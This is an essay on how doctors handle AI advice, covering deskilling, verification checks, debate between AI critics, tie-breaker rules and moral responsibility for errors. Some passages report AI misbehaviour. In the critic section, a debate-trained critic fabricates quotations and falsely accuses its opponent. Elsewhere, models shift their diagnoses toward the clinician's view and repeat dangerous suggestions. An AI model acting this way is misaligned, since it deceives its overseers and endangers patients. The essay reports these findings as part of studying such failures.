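Before doctors had chatbots, psychologists already disagreed about whether people trust machines too little or too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people moved their estimates further towards the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation.

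The two findings are compatible because people in the 2015 experiments turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while those in the 2019 experiments had mostly seen none. People seem to expect a machine to be nearly perfect and to forgive its errors less readily than a person's. Appreciation was also weaker among experts and when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. The specialists in the operation example are more likely to show aversion because they are experts, their own judgement conflicts with the advice, and they think they are watching the system make a mistake.

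Doctors' opinions of AI advice may not match how much it influences them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed chest X-rays with written advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much.

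Doctors differed widely in how they handled wrong advice, which each of them received twice. Among radiologists, 28% reached the right diagnosis both times and 28% were wrong both times. Among the other doctors, the figures were 17% and 42%. Neither experience nor any other trait the researchers measured predicted who would be misled, so a hospital can't assume that its senior doctors won't follow bad advice.

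### Why trust goes wrong

People learn whom to trust by finding out who was right, but doctors often don't find out. Suppose that in a year a surgeon sees 100 patients like the one in the operation example. She disagrees with the system about 26 of them, and later learns who was right in six of those cases. Even though the system is right in 69% of such disagreements, there is about a one in four chance that it will be right in no more than three of the six. She could then reasonably conclude that it is no better than she is.

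The feedback she does get may also mislead her. Patients who didn't need surgery usually recover from it too, so each recovery looks like proof that she was right to override the system.

**Seeing the advice first.** A doctor who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may look for evidence that fits it. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and doctors did worse with wrong advice if they saw it first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored at least as well overall as those who saw it second, and 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both results would make sense if people follow advice more when they see it first. With a good AI, that would raise average performance but make the remaining errors harder to catch.

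Asking the AI second creates the reverse problem. A language model may shift its answer toward the doctor's, so its agreement is weaker evidence for her diagnosis than she thinks. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for whether the AI's own list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had already seen the doctor's answer, even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore that answer, and in 3% when it had not seen the answer.

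**Confident wording.** Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so a fluent argument is not evidence that the answer is right. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, one model classified the mole and a language model then explained the result, whether or not it was correct. When the first model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

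A doctor who changes her mind whenever the AI disagrees may worry that her employer will wonder whether it needs her. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built an economic model of this worry in *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors*. In the model, a doctor and an AI can disagree for two reasons. The AI may have detected something on the scan that the doctor missed, or the two may have weighed the same findings differently. The doctor can accept the first kind of correction with little damage to her pride, but accepting the second kind amounts to admitting that the AI has better judgement.

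An AI that gives only its verdict can lead to more accurate diagnoses than one that shows its reasons. If the AI shows what it saw, everyone can tell whether a doctor who disagrees with it missed something or judged the same evidence differently. When the disagreement is about judgement, the best doctors rightly keep their own view. Weaker doctors would be more accurate if they followed the AI, but they keep their own view too, because they want to look like the best. If the AI gives only its verdict, even the best doctors will suspect that they missed something and follow it, so weaker doctors can follow it without looking less skilled.

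This result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about what doctors want and how well they reason. Still, it suggests that some overrides have little to do with the patient and that better explanations would not prevent them.

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible for their diagnoses made almost no difference to their accuracy in Liu and Wu's study, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. In the study, 96 doctors in China diagnosed ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Those told they were fully responsible were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a group that received no such instruction. Doctors told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time, though chance could explain that drop. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less well.

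A fourth group of doctors, who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, was right 71.7% of the time. This group and the one that shared responsibility revised their diagnoses about equally often, but their accuracy was very different. The more accurate group therefore chose better which diagnoses to change, rather than simply being more trusting or more sceptical. Each group had only 24 doctors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

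### Loss of skill

The doctors in all these experiments had learned their work largely without AI. As Lange warns, their ability to notice its mistakes may fade if they rely on it for years.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of these, down from 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

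Critics replied that something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, and the patients before and after may have differed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or more tired. Specialists with years of practice would also be unlikely to lose so much skill within months.

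The results with AI switched on partly support the critics. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was also below the 28.4% before they had AI. Lost skill should matter less while the AI is helping, so busier clinics or healthier patients probably account for part of the fall. The study is a good reason to watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is.

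It also shows how a hospital could overlook the problem. If the hospital looked only at the period after the AI was introduced, it would see that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI and 22.4% without it, and would conclude that the AI helped. But if part of that difference arose because doctors had become worse at working without the AI, that part would only offset a decline the AI had caused.

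In the operation example, even a moderate loss of skill would make the specialists' objections much less useful. Suppose their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, while the system's stays at 90% and errors remain independent. For every 100 recommendations, they would object to 34 instead of 26 but be right 7 times instead of 8. The share of correct objections would fall from 31% to 21%.

The hospital would then have good reason to overrule its specialists more often, which would give them less practice and could weaken their judgement further. A better system would not solve this problem, because doctors would see fewer of its mistakes and have fewer chances to learn to recognise them. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire that skill. After some years, a hospital could still have a surgeon in charge of every decision but nobody who can tell when the system is wrong.

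## Checks and rules for settling a disagreement

If surgeons can't reliably recognise bad advice by looking at it, they need to check something easier to judge, such as the facts it was based on. Before the patient arrives, the hospital should also set a rule for whose view prevails when no check settles the disagreement.

### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians have gone furthest in accepting proofs they can't follow. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no readable version because written ones ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one would take nearly seven years at a hundred pages a day.

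Volunteers certified the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate programs confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as worded there. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and they also found no errors.

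People therefore had to judge only whether the statement was the right one and whether the checking programs worked. They still can't say why the proof succeeds. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof is already 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

A person can sometimes accept a long argument after checking only parts of it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether an AI's conference schedule has any conflicts. She can pick requirements at random and check each against the records. If the schedule breaks 50 of 1,000 requirements, 45 random checks would miss all 50 only about one time in ten, however persuasively the AI defended its work. But more checks also give her more chances to make a mistake. If she gets one check in a hundred wrong and rejects the schedule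 at the first failure, she will reject a perfect schedule about 36% of the time over 45 checks. Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks a person should make, though they have tested the approach only with a second AI in the person's place.

The method works for a schedule because a schedule is sound if it meets every requirement. But the specialists could confirm every blood test the system cites in its case against surgery, and the advice could still be wrong because of something the system left out.

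### Checks before the decision

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that the field should stop trying to explain opaque systems after the fact and have experts verify their outputs instead. When experts can't verify a recommendation in time, they have to check its context.

The easiest check is whether the system had the right facts. The scan may belong to another patient with the same surname, or the blood test may date from before a transfusion. The units may also be wrong. Creatinine is a measure of kidney function, and a level of 90 is normal in the units British hospitals use but about ninety times too high in American units. The specialists can easily correct mistakes like these and run the system again.

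Doctors can also test a recommendation by changing one input. If the system switches to recommending surgery when they leave out last month's scan, they know which scan to look at again, even though they can't follow the computation. If the advice changes between runs on identical data, they should give it less weight.

Running an AI several times can improve its advice as well as test it. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system ran the hardest steps three times, and another AI settled any differences. When those steps ran only once, the system's score for detecting current side effects fell from 0.92 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. But repetition catches only errors that vary between runs. Liu, Li and colleagues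 (2026) point out in *Position* that if a model has learned a mistake consistently, every run will reproduce it.

A further test is worth ordering only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a test is right for 90% of patients who need surgery and 90% of those who don't, and its errors are independent of the system's and the specialists'. Before the test, the system has a 69% chance of being right in a disagreement. That chance rises to 95% if the test supports the system and falls to 20% if it supports the specialists. When the worst outcome of waiting is a few more weeks of pain, the test result could easily settle the disagreement.

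One such test would not settle the life-or-death version of the example, in which the specialists should operate unless the system's chance of being right is above 98%. They would operate whatever the result, so ordering the test would only delay surgery. Two such tests could change their minds, because the system's chance of being right would pass 99% if both results supported it and the second test didn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Examining a stable patient again after six hours is also a test, and often the best one available.

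### Silent running and override records

Other checks have to begin months earlier. One is the trial run suggested above, called a silent trial, in which staff don't see the system's advice. The National Health Service (NHS) evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began with a silent trial.

Silent trials can show that a system performs worse than earlier tests suggested. Gallifant and colleagues' system scored 0.92 on stored notes, but in a three-month silent trial in 2025 it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The comparison is not exact, because the later scores also cover details such as the likely cause. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the mix of patients and in how doctors wrote their notes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*,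 at most half of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even when the alert threshold was set so high that few patients reached it.

In the operation example, a silent trial can only partly show whether the surgeons or the system were right, because the surgeons' choice is always followed. When they remove an appendix against the system's hidden advice, a pathologist can examine it, and a healthy appendix counts in the system's favour. When they decide against an operation that the system would have recommended, they can see whether the patient comes back. But if they operate for a condition that might have healed by itself, their findings can't show whether it would have healed without surgery.

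The trial also has to include enough patients. To tell a system that is right in 69% of disagreements from one that is right in half, a hospital needs to know who was right in about 50 disagreements. That takes 200 patients if the hospital always learns who was right, but more than 800 if it learns this in only six of every 26 disagreements, as the surgeon in the earlier example did.

Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on guidance for silent trials, wants them to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Hospitals run them in very different ways. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor the systems they use or decide when to retire them.

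Once staff can see the advice, a hospital can keep learning by recording each override and what happened afterwards. It should record accepted advice too, or it will never find the cases in which a surgeon gave up a correct opinion to follow wrong advice. The surgeon must record her own view before she sees the system's, because people tend to remember having agreed all along.

Such a record is most useful if it includes the reason for each override. Suppose that over two years, surgeons overrode the system 30 times because the patient looked unwell, and were right 9 times. They also overrode it 20 times because of a finding that emerged after the system ran, and were right 16 times. Taken together, they were right in 25 of 50 cases, which would suggest that overriding made no difference. Sorting the cases by reason would show that the hospital should encourage the second kind of override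 and ask for another opinion before allowing the first.

### A second AI as critic

A specialist who can't find the flaw in a recommendation might recognise it if another AI pointed it out. Researchers have studied this mainly as a way to supervise AI that is more expert than its supervisors. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less expert judge chooses between them. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one AI, arguing for a single answer.

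Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both debate and consultancy on people without relevant expertise. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, and about half started with a false belief. The debate group then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and its accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The consultancy group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

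That is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The best results came from combining several people's votes after the debate and giving confident people more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other gave no added benefit.

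Carro and colleagues found that having a cheaper AI judge the debate, which a hospital might do to save the surgeon's time, mostly doesn't help. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the other four commercial models showed no clear gain, and a small open model, Gemma, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In three-member panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

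A simpler arrangement is for one AI to answer and another to criticise the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Criticism helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to report its objections without testing them. A single critique gave nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

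The second condition is a problem for medicine. If a critic objects that the patient's kidneys are failing, the specialists can look at her blood tests, but they may have no way to check an objection that patients like her usually die without surgery. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because the answers can be checked, and they leave open whether criticism helps when the answers can't be.

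Critics can also learn to cheat. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a critic that routinely made up quotations or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, and ignored the mathematics. A surgeon can catch an invented quotation by opening the patient's file, so a hospital should require critics to cite entries in it. The hospital should also choose a critic from a different developer, though two models trained on the same textbooks may still make the same errors.

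### Rules for who prevails

Checks will not settle every disagreement. Most hospitals then let the surgeon decide after seeing the advice. A hospital could instead require her to follow the advice, ask a third party to decide, or let the advice stand unless she records a reason for rejecting it. In the operation example, the choice of rule matters for only 26 patients in 100, because the specialists agree with the system's advice for the rest.

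Asking doctors to give a reason for overriding the system can improve decisions, whatever the law requires them to record, because the extra effort discourages weak overrides. Overriding raises accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right, so it matters what the hospital accepts as a reason. If it accepts "clinical judgement", surgeons will type that every time. It could instead require a fact that the system lacked, or evidence that the system does badly with similar patients.

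### The tie-breaker study

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a form of arbitration in which nobody sees anyone else's answer:

1. A person judges the case without AI.
2. The AI judges it separately.
3. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI, and that answer is final.

This amounts to a majority vote among three judges that stops as soon as two agree. The researchers simulated the rule on ten existing datasets rather than running it live. The datasets held more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths during a colonoscopy and spotting fake videos. For each case, the researchers worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided under the rule, then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice in the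 usual way.

The tie-breaker rule was more accurate in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 on average. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. The three clear losses were all on a task of recognising fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a second person's answer was close to chance.

The rule did better because people who disagreed with the AI rarely changed their minds. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while a tie-breaker who had not seen the AI's answer reached it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker did worse, rejecting its answer 47% of the time, while people who received its advice did so 80% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

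Applied to the 26 disagreements in the operation example, these rates give the following results:

| Who decides when they disagree | Disagreements settled correctly | Right decisions per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The specialists, ignoring the advice | 8 | 80 |
| The specialists, after seeing the advice | 12.5 | 84.5 |
| A second specialist, at the study's rates | 16.5 | 88.5 |
| The system | 18 | 90 |
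| A second specialist whose errors are independent | 20.8 | 92.8 |

Asking a second specialist to break the tie works better than the usual arrangement, but it beats always following the AI only if the second specialist doesn't share the first one's mistakes. At the study's rates, it does worse than always following the AI. Surgeons might do better than those rates, which are averages that include dermatologists and people guessing about hotel reviews. The specialists in the example have already discussed the patient and agreed, so another member of their team would add little. The hospital should ask a surgeon elsewhere and send the records without saying what anyone thinks.

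The tie-breaker should also be skilled. Berger and colleagues found that people gained most when the tie-breaker was among the best performers, and did worse than with ordinary advice when the tie-breaker was among the weakest. The tie-breaker has to judge only the disputed cases, which made up between 22% and 49% of the total in these data. A hospital could therefore reserve its most experienced surgeons for those cases, although this may be impossible in the middle of the night.

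### Keeping the two opinions separate

The tie-breaker rule also requires the AI to work without seeing the doctor's opinion. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggested that an AI's list of diagnoses shifts towards the doctor's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 difficult published cases.

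Each model first worked on a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and instructions to do its own analysis. When the clinician was an expert, the right diagnosis appeared in the model's answer 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained the right diagnosis. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped by almost 30 points, while some newer ones hardly changed.

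The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Physicians had graded the misleading next steps by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those in the deadliest category at least once, while the best version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 runs cut the average across all models from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions. It also helped when the clinician began her notes by stating that she was not confident in her reasoning.

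Arguing with a model after it gave a diagnosis revealed little about who was right. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis, it switched every time a clinician argued for the right one. But when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it also abandoned the right one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5, by contrast, kept a right diagnosis more than 90% of the time but accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time.

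Lopez and colleagues therefore recommend getting the AI's opinion first when a model's answers are easily swayed by the clinician's. But if the surgeon reads that opinion before forming her own, it may influence her. It is safest for her to write down her view where the system can't see it, and for the hospital to reveal both opinions at once. Even then, the two may not be fully independent, because a system that reads the patient's file will find the admitting doctor's note that the patient "probably needs theatre tonight", which may steer it just as the clinicians' lists did.

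### When people should have to obey

After a disaster, aviation adopted a rule that pilots must obey their collision-avoidance system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were heading for each other above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried the system, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on the two planes coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

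A ground controller who did not know what the systems had advised told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their system instructed them to climb, but they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules at the time did not make clear which instruction took priority. They now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

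Pilots can accept this because the system has better information than the controller for this one purpose. It measures the other plane's height and distance about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. Pilots also have no time to get a second opinion. Everyone agrees on the goal, and a needless climb usually does little more than burn some fuel and frighten people. Engineers can test the rule on huge numbers of simulated encounters, since physics determines which planes would have collided.

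Most important, the advice each system gives its crew is safe only if the other crew obeys its own system. At Überlingen, either source of instructions could have kept the planes apart if both crews had followed it. Instead, each crew followed a different source, and everyone on both planes died. Letting pilots judge for themselves which instructions to follow therefore makes the system less reliable, however good the pilots are.

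The operation example has almost none of these features. The specialists may have information that the system lacks, a wrong decision either way can be fatal, and nobody can simulate the patient. If one surgeon overrides the system, its advice to other surgeons is no less accurate. Some narrower medical cases do resemble aviation. An automated external defibrillator, the kind found in railway stations, analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm and won't give a shock unless it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct. Bystanders can't overrule it, and few people would want them to.

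### When a veto starts to do harm

Chess shows how the role of human judgement changes as machines improve. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people play with computer help. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. They won mostly by managing their computers well, comparing different programs and making them search critical positions more deeply.

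Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules the best of them on instinct will nearly always choose a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, almost every game is now a draw, so people have little room to improve on the programs' play.

The operation example shows that a more accurate system requires a stronger reason to override it. Suppose the specialists remain 80% accurate and all errors are independent. If the system is 90% accurate, it is right in 18 disagreements for every 8 in which the specialists are right. A reason for overriding it must then be at least 2.25 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. At 99%, the specialists are right in fewer than 1 disagreement in 25, and the reason must be about 25 times as common. By Berger and colleagues' formula, adding a second specialist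 who is right 80% of the time as an independent tie-breaker improves on the system only until the system's accuracy passes 94%. If the system is 99% accurate, the tie-breaker would reduce accuracy to less than 96%.

A human veto is hardest to justify in chess, where the player has no information about the position that the program lacks. But a surgeon can know things that were never entered into the system. A fact as telling as the rigid abdomen described earlier might justify overriding even a system that is right 99% of the time. If she only feels that something is wrong, she can re-examine the patient, enter her findings and run the system again.

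## Who is morally responsible when the advice fails

Suppose the hospital in the operation example ran a silent trial, checked the patient's data and asked an outside surgeon to break the tie. The surgeon agreed with the system, so the specialists cancelled the operation. Three days later, the patient died of a condition that surgery would have cured. Her husband asks who is responsible.

He may be asking who caused her death. The specialists helped cause it, since she would probably have lived if they had operated, but so did the outside surgeon, the managers who bought the system and the engineers who built it. He may instead be asking who had a duty to protect her, or who deserves blame for failing in that duty. Or he may want to know who will support her children, which is a question about compensation.

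Who caused a harm, who deserves blame for it and who owes compensation are separate questions, and their answers can differ. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle causes a death without deserving blame for it. A surgeon who operates drunk deserves blame even if the patient recovers. A hospital can owe a family money for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) distinguish prospective responsibility, which is a duty to look after someone, from retrospective responsibility, which is accountability for having failed in such a duty.

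### Control and knowledge

People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they had control (they were free to act otherwise) and knowledge (they could reasonably have foreseen the harm). A surgeon who didn't consider the risk can still be blamed if a reasonable person in her place would have foreseen the harm.

In the operation example, the specialists' choice and the patient's true condition give four possible outcomes:

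| | System right: she doesn't need surgery | System wrong: she needs surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists follow the advice | She recovers without an operation | She dies untreated |
| Specialists reject the advice | She has a needless operation, which could kill her | Surgery saves her |

The specialists have the same control and knowledge in all four cases. They can choose whether to operate. If errors are independent, they know that the system is right in about 69% of such disagreements, but they can't tell whether it is right this time. So cancelling the operation is equally reasonable whether the patient recovers or dies.

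They could foresee that following the advice might kill her, but also that rejecting it was risky. They deserve blame if they took a risk that was clearly worse than the alternative, or if they skipped an easy check that would have removed a risk. If nobody checked that the scan was hers, they deserve some blame even if she recovers.

Blaming people by outcome alone would punish good decisions. Suppose, in the earlier example, that surgery kills 2 patients in 100 and that everyone who needs it but goes without dies. Over two groups of 26 disagreements, the specialists can expect to lose about one patient if they always operate and 16 if they always follow the system. Operating is clearly the right decision, yet 18 of the 26 operations in each group will turn out to be needless. A hospital that disciplined surgeons for every needless operation would punish the right decision 18 times in each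 group and give surgeons a reason to withhold surgery from patients who would die without it. Blaming by outcome would also spare a surgeon who followed the system without opening the patient's file, as long as the patient happened to do well.

A bad outcome is still a good reason to look into how people made the decision. It is also natural for a surgeon to feel terrible about a death she could not have prevented. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would try to console the driver, but they would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, and it does not imply guilt.

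Smith and colleagues argue that clinicians with an opaque AI face a dilemma, because they are at fault if they follow wrong advice or reject right advice, and they can't tell which kind they have. That last claim is too strong, since doctors in experiments could to some extent tell right advice from wrong. The dilemma also depends on judging clinicians by results. If colleagues judge a surgeon by how she decided, she can avoid blame by deciding well.

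To judge whether a clinician decided well, people would first have to agree on what deciding well means when an AI system with a better record contradicts her. Many clinicians don't know what others will expect of them. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist said that Jordanian law did not settle who was liable for wrong AI advice, which made each decision with AI feel "like standing on sand".

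### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems fitting to blame someone although no person meets the conditions for blame. His argument has five steps:

1. It is just to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
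2. With an ordinary machine, the maker tells the user what to expect, so the user answers for normal operation and the maker for defects. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so its maker can't predict what it will do or tell the user what to expect.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has better information than its operator.
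5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to deserve blame.

Matthias thought that people would not give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do tasks such as automated diagnosis. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. When it wrongly diagnoses a healthy man with cancer, they can reply that they chose the less dangerous kind of error. An expert can't check each result either, because a clinic with an expert available to do so would not need the program.

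In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons and reaches a more drastic conclusion. An autonomous weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its designers can answer for its actions. The officer who sent it did not control what it did, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such weapons. He concedes that an army could insist on blaming the officer, but officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument.

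Sparrow's conclusion does not carry over well to hospitals. Medicine already accepts some deaths for which nobody is to blame. A patient may die of an anaesthetic allergy that no test would have revealed, and hospitals rightly keep using anaesthetics. If an AI system halves the number of wrong decisions, refusing it just so that someone can always be blamed for the rest would do patients more harm than good.

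Matthias's argument also fits the operation example only loosely, because the specialists make the decision. In addition, many medical systems don't learn during use, since their makers change them only in updates. The makers still can't predict each recommendation, but they may not need to in order to be responsible. Matthias considers the reply that they can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, and rejects it because a good average doesn't rule out errors. By that standard, surgeons could not be responsible for operations. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills 2 patients in 100 can't predict which patients will die, but she can still be responsible for her decision to operate. Likewise, a developer who knows that a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 can be responsible for selling it.

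### Choices made before the patient arrived

Smith and colleagues argue that developers meet both conditions for blame. Nobody forces them to sell medical AI, and they can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong and that a clinician will sometimes accept the mistake. They therefore have a duty to work out how the system might harm patients, and to reduce each risk or explain why it is too small to matter. Warning clinicians to double-check the advice fulfills only part of this duty, because developers can also foresee that clinicians will miss some errors, especially when the system is marketed as doing what clinicians can't.

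The same reasoning applies to hospitals. Suppose the managers relied on the maker's figure of 90% and skipped the silent trial, which would have revealed that the system gives poor advice for patients with kidney failure. Such a patient then dies because the specialists followed its advice. The managers could have run the trial and foreseen the danger of skipping it, so they deserve more blame than the specialists, who had no way of knowing about the problem.

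Clinicians may also have less freedom than they appear to. Smith and colleagues imagine that a national body has endorsed a system, the hospital has paid for it, the clinician's insurer expects her to use it and the patient wants her to. She can still refuse, but the company that chose to build the system was under no such pressure.

Sharing responsibility this widely makes it harder to assign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people and machines in a complex system affect one another, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who contributed what. Smith and colleagues concede that nobody could trace a bad recommendation to a particular engineer, and suggest treating the company as a single responsible agent. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* similarly answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility through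 the military chain of command.

Even so, some harms will be nobody's fault. The system will be wrong about some patients even when the developers have tested it well, the hospital has run its trial, and the specialists have checked everything they could. Careful surgeons who work without AI are also wrong about some patients.

When a patient dies after an opaque system gives wrong advice, nobody may be able to tell whether the error was unavoidable or came from a defect that the developers should have found. By contrast, if a surgeon misreads a scan, her colleagues can look at it and judge whether a competent surgeon might have made the same mistake. A hospital can reduce the doubt about an opaque system's errors by keeping a copy of the exact data and version of the system behind each recommendation, so that investigators can run the case again.

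### Agreeing to answer for the system

Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person who takes a prestigious office should agree, in exchange for the prestige, to answer for what the machines do. The agreement might be that person's only link to a machine's actions. A hospital could ask its medical director to accept such a role.

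Signing an agreement probably cannot make someone deserve blame. If the medical director had no say over how the system worked, blaming her for its mistakes would be as unfair as blaming Sparrow's officer. But she can agree to take on other duties, such as explaining to the husband what happened, apologising to him and making sure the fault doesn't recur. She can carry these out only if she has the power to switch the system off. If she had that power and left the system running after the override records had shown a problem, she may also deserve blame in the ordinary way.

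The husband needs money whether or not anyone is to blame. Matthias himself points out that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and *Accidental injustice* (2024) says law reform should consider pooling the risk of harm from medical AI. Smith and colleagues agree that patients need compensation but deny that it is enough. A lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and health even if her employer pays. A company that is never held responsible for its errors has little reason to make its system safer than profit requires.

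### The person nearest the harm

In practice, the greater danger may be that people blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

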